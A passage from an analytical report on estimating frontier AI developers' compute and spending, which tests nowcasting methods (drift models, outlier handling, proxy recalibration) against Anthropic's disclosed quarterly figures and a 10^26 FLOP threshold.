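| 12 | 3.8–6.5 | 3.4–7.4 | 2.7–9.4 |
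| 24 | 3.8–6.5 | 3.1–8.1 | 2.1–11.7 |

A $\sigma_c$ of 0.05 means the price typically changes by about 19% over a year, and 0.10 means about 41%. OpenAI's apparent price fall in 2025 would be a change of 3.6 standard deviations with the smaller value and 1.8 with the larger. If the fall was real, 0.05 is too small for a year like that.

After twelve months with a constant price, the fixed model's 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time, as it should. The interval from the model with $\sigma_c = 0.10$ contains it over 99.9% of the time, so allowing for a shift makes its interval far wider than necessary. If the price has shifted by 35%, the fixed model's interval contains the true value only 41% of the time, compared with 71% for $\sigma_c = 0.05$ and 98% for $\sigma_c = 0.10$.

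A drifting factor also makes the model's estimates adjust more slowly to good data. When spending comes in 10% above the prediction, a model with a fixed price and little measurement noise attributes nearly all of the excess to more chips. If the model assigns equal probability to a jump in price and a jump in compute, it attributes only half of the excess to chips, even when chips account for all of it.

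### Sudden breaks and stray readings

A random walk suits gradual change, but some shifts happen within weeks. In a regime-switching model, the factor is usually stable but has a small chance of jumping in any given month. Suppose ordinary surprises have a standard deviation of 0.10 and each month has a 2% chance of a break, which adds a jump with a standard deviation of 0.30. A reading 28% above the prediction raises the probability of a break from 2% to only 10%, while a reading 42% above raises it to 62%. The model's intervals therefore stay narrow in calm periods, and its estimates change sharply only after large surprises.

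The 2% is an assumption, and past data can do little to improve it. Ecuador had four major downturns or slowdowns in two decades, and even four is a small number for estimating how often regimes change. A jump in the power data could also reflect real growth in compute, since a large new data center looks the same as a break in the conversion factor. Telling them apart still requires another proxy or an anchor.

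Heavy-tailed noise handles a different problem, the single bad reading. With Student-t errors, the filter multiplies a reading's usual weight by roughly

$$\frac{\nu + 1}{\nu + u^2},$$

where a smaller $\nu$ means heavier tails. At $\nu = 4$, a reading three times its usual error away from the prediction gets 38% of the normal weight, and one five times away gets 17%. This protects the estimate from a misreported cloud bill. It does harm after a lasting shift, because the filter will treat the first accurate readings as mistakes. Deleting suspicious readings is riskier still, since the model then ignores any chance that they were right and its intervals come out too narrow.

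*How Should We Model Outliers in Nowcasting?* (Hong, 2026) identifies two current approaches in economics: the t-distribution and a mixture that occasionally multiplies the size of a shock. The t-distribution can make intervals too wide in normal periods. In *Nowcasting Growth using Google Trends Data* (2020), a model with t-distributed errors had an interval wide enough to include the pandemic trough, but its intervals were already very wide before the pandemic, and it struggled with the recovery.

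### Modelling the cause

When the estimator knows why a factor is changing, it is better to model the cause than to widen the interval. For power, the average H100e per megawatt follows from the chips a developer adds:

$$k_t = (1 - n_t)\,k_{t-1} + n_t\,k_t^{\text{new}}$$

Here $n_t$ is the share of the fleet's power that is new that month and $k_t^{\text{new}}$ is the efficiency of the new chips. In the earlier example, where OpenAI triples its power in 2026 and adds only Blackwells, steady growth would raise its average efficiency from 917 to about 1,040 by midyear and 1,110 by December. The same equation works for prices if the price of new contracts replaces the efficiency of new chips and shares of the fleet are measured in H100e.

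A random walk then only has to cover the error in this calculation. On Epoch AI's estimates, the log of OpenAI's H100e per megawatt rose by 0.36 in 2025. Uncertainty about how quickly chips reached OpenAI leaves an error of only about 0.10. Modelling the cause is therefore the best option for newer chips, whose specifications and total sales outsiders know. It helps less with contract prices and not at all with unannounced deals, so the model should keep some random drift.

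### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is a well-documented case of a proxy that drifted while official figures kept arriving. It used the volume of certain Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) typically published two weeks late. Google picked the searches from 50 million candidates to fit 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some matched by coincidence, and the developers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which has the same season as flu.

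Google Flu Trends missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season, and Google revised it. From August 2011 the revised version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. Its estimates were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and at one point in the next season were more than double the CDC's figure. The most likely cause was changes to Google's search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting additional searches, and in early 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could increase flu searches even if flu cases did not increase.

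The errors would have been easy to detect, because one week's error predicted the next week's. Over the same period, the mean absolute error was 0.486 for Google Flu Trends and 0.311 for a simple projection from older CDC data and the season. A model that combined the two and corrected for Google's recent errors reduced it to 0.232. Recalibration thus halved the error of the search data, and adding the search data to the official data reduced the error by a quarter.

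This supports keeping a drifting proxy and recalibrating it. It also suggests that an estimator should always compare a nowcast with a simple extrapolation from the last anchor, a baseline that Google Flu Trends failed to beat.

### GDP nowcasts in 2020

The pandemic changed the relation between GDP and its monthly indicators within weeks. On July 31, 2020, the New York Fed's nowcast put second-quarter growth at an annual rate of −13.75%, according to The Money Illusion's *Nowcast bleg* (2020). The official estimate, published the day before, was −32.9%. The bank suspended the nowcast in September 2021.

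*The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes the replacement model. The sizes of its shocks follow random walks, so a run of surprises raises the probability it assigns to more of them. Occasional outliers can multiply a shock by two to five. The model also has a separate COVID factor, active only from March to September 2020.

The researchers reconstructed what this model would have estimated each week with the data then available. After the April employment figures came out, its second-quarter estimate fell to −143.1%, which is impossible because GDP can't fall by more than 100%. A compute model in logs can't produce a fall that large. By the end it had recovered to −36.4%, much closer to the official figure than the original had been. For the third quarter it gave 24.9%, compared with an official 33.1%.

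Its final 68% intervals for the two quarters were only 2.8 and 2.7 percentage points wide, while the errors were 3.5 and 8.2 points. Letting volatility adapt to recent surprises didn't make the intervals wide enough when the economy changed in a new way.

The added flexibility apparently did not hurt accuracy in normal times. From 2006 to 2019, the new model's mean squared error just before the official release was 1.3, compared with 1.5 for the old one. From late 2020 to early 2023, the new model's error was 7.7, so its typical miss grew from about 1.1 to 2.8 percentage points. The test also overstates the model's accuracy, because the model's designers knew about the pandemic and chose the dates of the COVID factor afterward.

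### Night lights and national accounts

For countries with weak statistics, even the official figure may be wrong, and no better one comes later. In *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012) combined official growth with growth predicted from satellite measurements of light at night. They studied growth from 1992–93 to 2005–06 in 113 low- and middle-income countries, 30 of which had very poor national accounts.

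Their model has two noisy measurements of true growth $y$:

$$z = y + \varepsilon_z, \qquad x = \beta y + \varepsilon_x$$

Official growth is $z$ and growth in light is $x$. They regressed $z$ on $x$ to get a prediction $\hat{z}$, then took a weighted average, $\lambda z + (1-\lambda)\hat{z}$. If the two errors are independent, the most accurate weight on official growth is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma_x^2\sigma_y^2}{\sigma_z^2(\beta^2\sigma_y^2 + \sigma_x^2) + \sigma_x^2\sigma_y^2},$$

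where $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of true growth and the other two are the variances of the errors.

The formula has four unknowns, but the data supply only three statistics: the variances of $z$ and $x$ and their covariance. To solve for the unknowns, Henderson and colleagues assumed that 90% of the variance in official growth was real in the 83 countries with better data. This gave official growth a weight of 0.85 for those countries and 0.48 for the other 30.

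For Myanmar, official growth of 10.0% a year and a lights prediction of 3.3% combine to 6.5%. For Burundi, −0.7% and 2.9% combine to 1.1%. These results depend on how much of the variance in the better-data countries is assumed to be real. If only 60% was, the weight on official growth for the other 30 countries falls from 0.48 to 0.26.

Compute estimates should therefore leave room for error in the anchor. Chan and colleagues allow for it by letting monthly estimates match an official total only approximately. Estimates should match OpenAI's figure for its own power closely, but its figure for Anthropic's power only loosely. As with the national accounts, someone has to judge how reliable each figure is, because the data can't show this.

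### Few anchors, fast growth and chosen disclosures

In all three cases, as with compute, a proxy's meaning can change for reasons unrelated to the quantity it measures. The main difference is that there is less data on compute to reveal such a change. The CDC published a new figure every week, while OpenAI has published three annual ones. Anthropic's quarterly accounts will help, but it would take five consecutive quarters above the prediction for such a run to have less than a 5% chance of happening by luck. The night-lights method used data from 113 countries, and there are only about five frontier developers.

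Fast growth makes old figures less useful. CDC data three weeks old still predicted current flu better than Google did, whereas a developer that triples its fleet every year will, after a year, have three times the capacity it last disclosed. Extrapolation helps only if the trend holds, and Epoch AI cautions that the evidence is too thin for stable trendlines. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12, its growth will slow from 3-fold to 2.5-fold a year, and an estimate that still assumed 3-fold growth would be 44% too high after two years.

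Fast growth makes errors less serious in one way. When a fleet triples every year, a 35% error in its size is equivalent to getting the date wrong by just over three months. For an economy growing 2% a year, the same error would be equivalent to fifteen years.

Unlike statistical agencies, which publish on a schedule, an AI developer can wait until it has a good number to report. The estimator can allow for this by modeling the decision to publish. Suppose OpenAI would release a power figure 80% of the time after above-average growth and 40% of the time otherwise. If it releases nothing, the chance that growth was below average rises from 50% to 75%. Given the growth uncertainty in the earlier projection to November 2026, that silence would lower the estimate of OpenAI's fleet by about 12%. Both publication rates are guesses, and OpenAI may stay quiet for other reasons, such as a coming stock-market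 listing. Satellite images of its data centers, like those of Myanmar's night lights, don't depend on what the subject chooses to publish.

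## How estimates compare with figures disclosed later

Anthropic's accounts allow a direct test of how well annual totals predict spending between them. An estimator can use only the totals for 2024 and 2025 to estimate spending for periods within and after those years, then compare the estimates with the reported figures. The calculations here are illustrative, and they test estimates of spending rather than FLOP because the accounts don't report how many operations Anthropic's chips performed.

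### Seven quarters of spending

Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion, a threefold increase on 2024. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025 and $9.863 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The first-half figures are $2.33 billion for 2025 and $8.945 billion for 2026. Subtraction gives about $2.05 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and $2.95 billion for the fourth.

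Revenue per dollar of compute can be used to split compute spending in the first half of 2026 into about $3.39 billion in the first quarter and $5.56 billion in the second. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, second-quarter compute costs were 300% higher than a year earlier, which implies spending of $0.94 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.39 billion in the second.

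Revenue provides a check on that last number. Fortune (2026) reports second-quarter 2025 revenue of $787 million, which leaves $376 million of the half-year total for the first quarter. Anthropic earned 40 cents per dollar it spent on compute that quarter, so its compute bill was again $0.94 billion.

For the test, suppose spending grows smoothly and the annual total rises by a factor of $R$. If the latest total is $T$, the first half of that year and the first half of the next should come to

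$$\frac{T}{1+\sqrt{R}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{TR}{1+\sqrt{R}}.$$

With $T$ at $7.33 billion and $R$ at 3, the formulas give $2.68 billion for the first half of 2025, which is 15% too high, and $8.05 billion for the first half of 2026, which is 10% too low. The same curve also gives quarterly estimates.

| Quarter | Actual spending | Estimate from annual totals | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.94 billion | $1.16 billion | +23% |
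| Q2 2025 | $1.39 billion | $1.52 billion | +10% |
| Q3 2025 | $2.05 billion | $2.01 billion | −2% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.95 billion | $2.64 billion | −10% |
| Q1 2026 | $3.39 billion | $3.48 billion | +3% |
| Q2 2026 | $5.56 billion | $4.57 billion | −18% |
| Q3 2026 | $9.86 billion | $6.02 billion | −39% |

The estimated curve is too flat during 2025. Spending more than doubled between the two halves of the year, an annual pace of 4.6-fold, while the annual totals suggest threefold growth. Comparing two annual totals mostly measures growth around the turn of the year, so it understated the acceleration during 2025.

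Luck also helped keep the error for the first half of 2026 to 10%. Spending grew only 15% in the first quarter, far less than in any other quarter in the table, which brought it back to the curve just before growth sped up again.

### How much depends on the growth rate

"Threefold" is a rounded number. If the true ratio was 2.5, the estimate for the first half of 2026 falls to $7.1 billion, which is 21% too low. If it was 3.5, the estimate is $8.9 billion, which is almost exactly right. The press figure of $2.5 billion for 2024 implies a ratio of 2.9, which makes the estimate 11% too low.

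Adding an older annual total does not show which growth rate to use. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI, so its annual spending grew about 4.1-fold a year on average from 2023 to 2025. That rate gives an estimate of $10.0 billion for the first half of 2026, which is 11% too high. Assuming that growth would keep slowing would have given a much worse estimate. Growth fell from 5.6-fold in 2024 to threefold in 2025, and another fall of the same proportion would mean 1.6-fold growth in 2026, or $11.7 billion for the whole year, but Anthropic had already spent $18.8 billion by the end of September.

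With a standard deviation of 0.03 on the monthly growth rate, as in the earlier projection for OpenAI, the 90% intervals would have included the actual figures for both periods. They are $5.4 billion to $12.1 billion for the first half of 2026 and $3.2 billion to $11.2 billion for the third quarter. Halving the standard deviation narrows the third-quarter interval to between $4.4 billion and $8.2 billion, and the actual figure of $9.9 billion is $1.7 billion above the top of that range.

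This supports the wider setting only weakly. Both periods come from one company during one acceleration, so they are closer to one test than two.

### What an estimator could have known in May

Reuters' *Anthropic nears first quarterly profit, agrees to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion monthly* (2026) appeared on May 20, five months before Anthropic's public filing. Adding two full months of the reported rent to the smooth curve would have raised the first-half estimate from $8.05 billion to $10.5 billion, which is 18% too high and a larger error than ignoring the deal would have produced.

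The estimate was too high partly because Anthropic paid a reduced rate in May and June. If that rate was half the full one, which is only a guess, the estimate falls to $9.3 billion, still 4% too high. The estimate may also double-count some capacity, since a curve based on threefold growth already includes new capacity. The rent should be added in full only if it pays for capacity beyond that growth.

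For the third quarter, the same method comes within 1% of the actual bill, but only because two errors nearly cancel. Three months of the announced rent at the full rate come to $3.75 billion, and adding that to the curve gives $9.77 billion. Short-term compute actually cost $5.0 billion that quarter, $1.25 billion more than the announced rent. The remaining, ordinary capacity cost about $4.9 billion, so the curve was $1.2 billion too high.

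Fundraising documents offered a more direct proxy. Quartz (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that compute took 71 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first quarter and that Anthropic projected 56 cents for the second. Reuters gave revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter and an expected $10.9 billion or more for the second. Multiplying gives

$$0.71 \times 4.8 + 0.56 \times 10.9 \approx \$9.5 \text{ billion},$$

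which is 6% too high. The first-quarter part, $3.41 billion, is within 1% of the figure from the accounts. Nearly all the error comes from the second quarter, which was still a forecast.

Updating the estimate with newer revenue data then made it less accurate. In August, documents seen by Bloomberg showed second-quarter revenue above $11.5 billion, according to Fortune. Repeating the multiplication with the new revenue figures gives $9.8 billion, which is 10% too high. Anthropic's compute bill depends on its capacity, not customer demand, so the extra revenue lowered compute's share of revenue to 48 cents per dollar without raising the bill. An estimator should convert a projection like this into dollars once and keep that amount when revenue changes.

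A Kalman filter would combine the May projection with the trend. If the projection has a standard deviation of 0.10 on the log scale, the filter gives it 86% of the weight. The merged estimate is $9.3 billion, 4% above the disclosed figure, with an interval of $8.0 billion to $10.8 billion. That interval contains the disclosed figure and is less than half as wide as the one from annual totals alone. But the 0.10 is an assumption, and someone choosing it in May would have had little evidence to base it on.

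The profit forecast in the same documents was much less accurate. Anthropic expected a second-quarter operating profit of $559 million and reported $974 million. According to the newsletter Analytics Drift, the forecast excluded the cost of stock-based pay. The reported figure presumably includes that cost, so the real gap may be larger. Profit is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest errors in revenue and costs can cause large errors in profit, which makes it a poor basis for estimating compute.

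### Press figures against filed figures

The press total for Anthropic's 2025 spending was $6.8 billion, 7% below the $7.33 billion in the accounts. Epoch AI used a 90% range of $5.67 billion to $8.16 billion for this input, which includes the filed figure. Some of the difference may be due to definitions, since the press figure was for cloud compute and Anthropic's expense line covers "compute and infrastructure".

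For 2024, the press figure of $2.5 billion is close to $2.4 billion, a third of $7.33 billion. Because "threefold" is rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from $2.1 billion to $2.9 billion, so the match is only weak evidence that the press figure is accurate.

The accounts also help check estimates of the spending rate at a single date, which is harder to estimate. Epoch AI put Anthropic's annualized rate at the end of 2024 at $3.58 billion, below the $4.0 billion that smooth growth implied. The first-quarter bill of $0.94 billion annualizes to $3.8 billion. Because spending was rising, the rate at the start of that quarter was presumably lower. If spending rose during the quarter at the same pace as in the next two quarters, the rate at the start of the year was about $3.1 billion.

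Epoch's adjustment was therefore in the right direction but too small, leaving its estimate 16% too high instead of 29%. At Epoch's price of $1.95 per H100e-hour, the corrected rate pays for about 180,000 H100e, compared with Epoch's estimate of 209,000. The published interval, 145,000 to 298,000, contains both. This only partly tests the interval, because the price is still Epoch's estimate.

For the end of 2025, the estimate was too low rather than too high. A smooth curve through the press totals gives a rate of $10.8 billion, about 14% below the $12.6 billion that the quarterly accounts suggest. Replacing the press totals with the filed ones gives $12.1 billion, which is 4% too low, so the wrong press total caused more of the error than the assumption of smooth growth did.

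Estimates based on leaked bills from a single supplier can be tested too. By Where's Your Ed At's figures, Amazon received 54% of the press total for 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. If Amazon's share had stayed at 54%, Anthropic's nine-month bill would have been $4.9 billion. The bill was $4.38 billion, so the estimate was 12% too high because Amazon's apparent share had risen to 61% within a year. The leaked figure was still a valid minimum for total spending.

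Journalists' figures were most accurate when they had seen the accounts themselves. Reuters took the $7.33 billion figure from a copy of the prospectus and published it in late September, about four weeks before the public version appeared. A figure from a leaked draft of audited accounts warrants a much smaller margin of error than one from fundraising talks, even when the same news agency reports both.

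### From spending to capacity

Estimates of capacity growth can be wrong even when the spending data are accurate. Anthropic's compute bill rose 78% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, but part of that rise came from higher prices, because short-term compute costs more.

The size of that part depends on contracts that outsiders can't see. In the earlier illustration, Anthropic pays $1.70 per H100e-hour for long-term capacity and $3.30 for short-term capacity, and splits its third-quarter spending equally between them. If all its second-quarter capacity cost $1.70, its fleet grew by only 35% between the two quarters. Anthropic also had some SpaceX capacity in the second quarter, so the true growth was probably between 35% and 78%.

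The distortion should eventually reverse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centers open. Its compute could then grow faster than its spending on compute, and anyone still using the 2026 average price would underestimate its compute. Until then, growing use of short-term compute may push the average price up further.

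Official chip counts are a better test of capacity estimates, but they are rare and cover suppliers instead of developers. Epoch AI's estimates were 15% too low for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and its initial estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was 79% too high.

The satellite method's two near-perfect results were for cooling capacity, not chips. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a full count of its chips, so Epoch AI's intervals for the two companies' capacity remain untested. The estimates of OpenAI's capacity based on power and on spending agree, but that doesn't validate the intervals, because both estimates could be wrong in the same way.

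### Confidence grades for single models

Epoch AI gives each estimate of a model's training compute one of three confidence grades. "Confident" means a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way, "likely" a factor of 10 and "speculative" a factor of 31. The grades matter a good deal for questions about legal thresholds. For each grade, the table shows the chance that a model estimated at 10^27 FLOP actually used less than 10^26, assuming lognormal errors.

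| Grade | Standard deviation of the log | 90% interval | Chance of being below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.67 | 3.3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 | 0.03% |
| Likely | 1.40 | 10^26 to 10^28 | 5% |
| Speculative | 2.09 | 3.2 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^28 | 14% |

An estimate with the lowest grade could plausibly be ten times too high. Even estimates with the top grade are much less precise than the spending figures, with a standard deviation six times the 0.11 implied by Epoch's range for Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill.

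The one useful comparison with known values is Epoch AI's test of benchmark-based estimates, in which the average error was a factor of 2.2. If that is a geometric average and the errors are lognormal, a 90% interval should span a factor of about 5 either way, which is between the "confident" and "likely" grades. But such a test covers only models whose developers disclosed their compute, and the method may do worse on secretive developers' newest models.

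### Claude models and the 10^26 threshold

Outside figures for the largest models of 2026 are around 10^27 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) attributes such a figure to Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. This is weak evidence because the article gives no method and names no model, and a high figure supported Sacks's argument that a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP was too low.

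Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, stated in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. The outside figures are about ten times higher, but they may still be correct, because they describe the largest models and "most" leaves room for a few of that size. The largest model of 2026 could also belong to another developer.

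Anthropic's spending is compatible with both statements. With the one-quarter lag that Denain and Wu used, Claude models released in 2026 correspond to spending from October 2025 to September 2026, which comes to $21.8 billion. Suppose 66% went to research, training and internal use, as in the first half of 2026, and 10% of that went to final runs. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilization, those runs would total

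$$\frac{\$1.44 \text{ billion}}{\$2} \times 3{,}600 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.35 \approx 9 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}.$$

If Anthropic released eight models and one of them took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the other seven would average about 5.6 × 10^25. Most Claude models would then be below 10^26, and the largest would be five times that figure.

A Claude model trained with 10^27 FLOP is harder to fit within the budget for final runs, though not impossible. On the same assumptions it would cost $1.6 billion, slightly more than that entire budget. If final runs took 23% of R&D spending, as Denain and Wu estimated for MiniMax, their total compute would be 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which would leave room for one such model. If heavy use of reinforcement learning cut utilization to 15%, the original total would fall to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

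McCandlish did not say how compute was counted, which could matter more than the word "most". Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a base model, then releases it and four updates that each add 2 × 10^25 FLOP. All five models are above 10^26 FLOP if each count includes the base model's training, but only the base model is above it if the count for each update covers only that update's training. The European and Californian rules use cumulative compute, so a model could be under the threshold by a company's internal count but over it by the legal one.

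Sacra notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 use the same underlying model with different safeguards. Counting them as one model or two could change whether a claim about "most" models is true.

An estimator can still use McCandlish's statement because it gives an upper limit, whereas a legal threshold gives a lower one. Suppose the estimate for a typical 2026 Claude model was centered on 10^26 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 1.0 on the log scale. Taken literally, the statement rules out everything above the center. The median then falls to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the 90% interval narrows from 1.9 × 10^25–5.2 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^25–9.4 × 10^25. However, if he left out the compute behind earlier base models, the new interval is too low for any question about the law.

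### Errors along the chain

The comparisons with known values involve different companies and periods, so they show only roughly how errors grow from one step to the next.

| Quantity | Source of the estimate | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 spending | Press reports | 7% |
| Anthropic's spending, first half of 2026 | Annual totals only | 10% |
| Anthropic's spending rate, end of 2024 | Press totals and Epoch AI's judgment | 16% |
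| Anthropic's spending, third quarter of 2026 | Annual totals only | 39% |
| Blackwell chips sold | Nvidia's revenue and prices | 15% |
| Trainium2 chips | Mainly two large data centers | 79% |
| Training FLOP of single models | Benchmark scores | A factor of 2.2 on average |

The accuracy of a spending estimate depends more on the time since the last total than on where that total came from. The nine months from the end of 2025 to September 2026 were enough to make a good estimate poor. Estimates of chip counts can be nearly as accurate as spending estimates or far less accurate, depending on what the supplier publishes. Training compute estimates are the least certain because they include the errors from earlier steps and also require a training share and a utilization rate, which outsiders mostly guess.

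Epoch AI's range covered Anthropic's 2025 spending. The range implied by its 2024 calculation, roughly $2.8 billion to $4.6 billion a year, also covered the corrected spending rate. Two successes are too few to establish that 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, since intervals that contain it only 70% of the time would pass both tests about half the time. For frontier training compute, there are almost no disclosed figures to check estimates against. McCandlish's statement doesn't name a model, so it can't be used to check any particular estimate.

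Anthropic's next annual report should provide another test by the end of March 2027. Across the seven quarters, spending grew by an average of 48% a quarter, and the log of quarterly growth had a standard deviation of 0.15. If the fourth quarter of 2026 follows the same pattern, Anthropic will spend about $14.6 billion in that quarter, with a 90% interval of $10.6 billion to $20.1 billion. The full year would come to $33 billion, give or take several billion.
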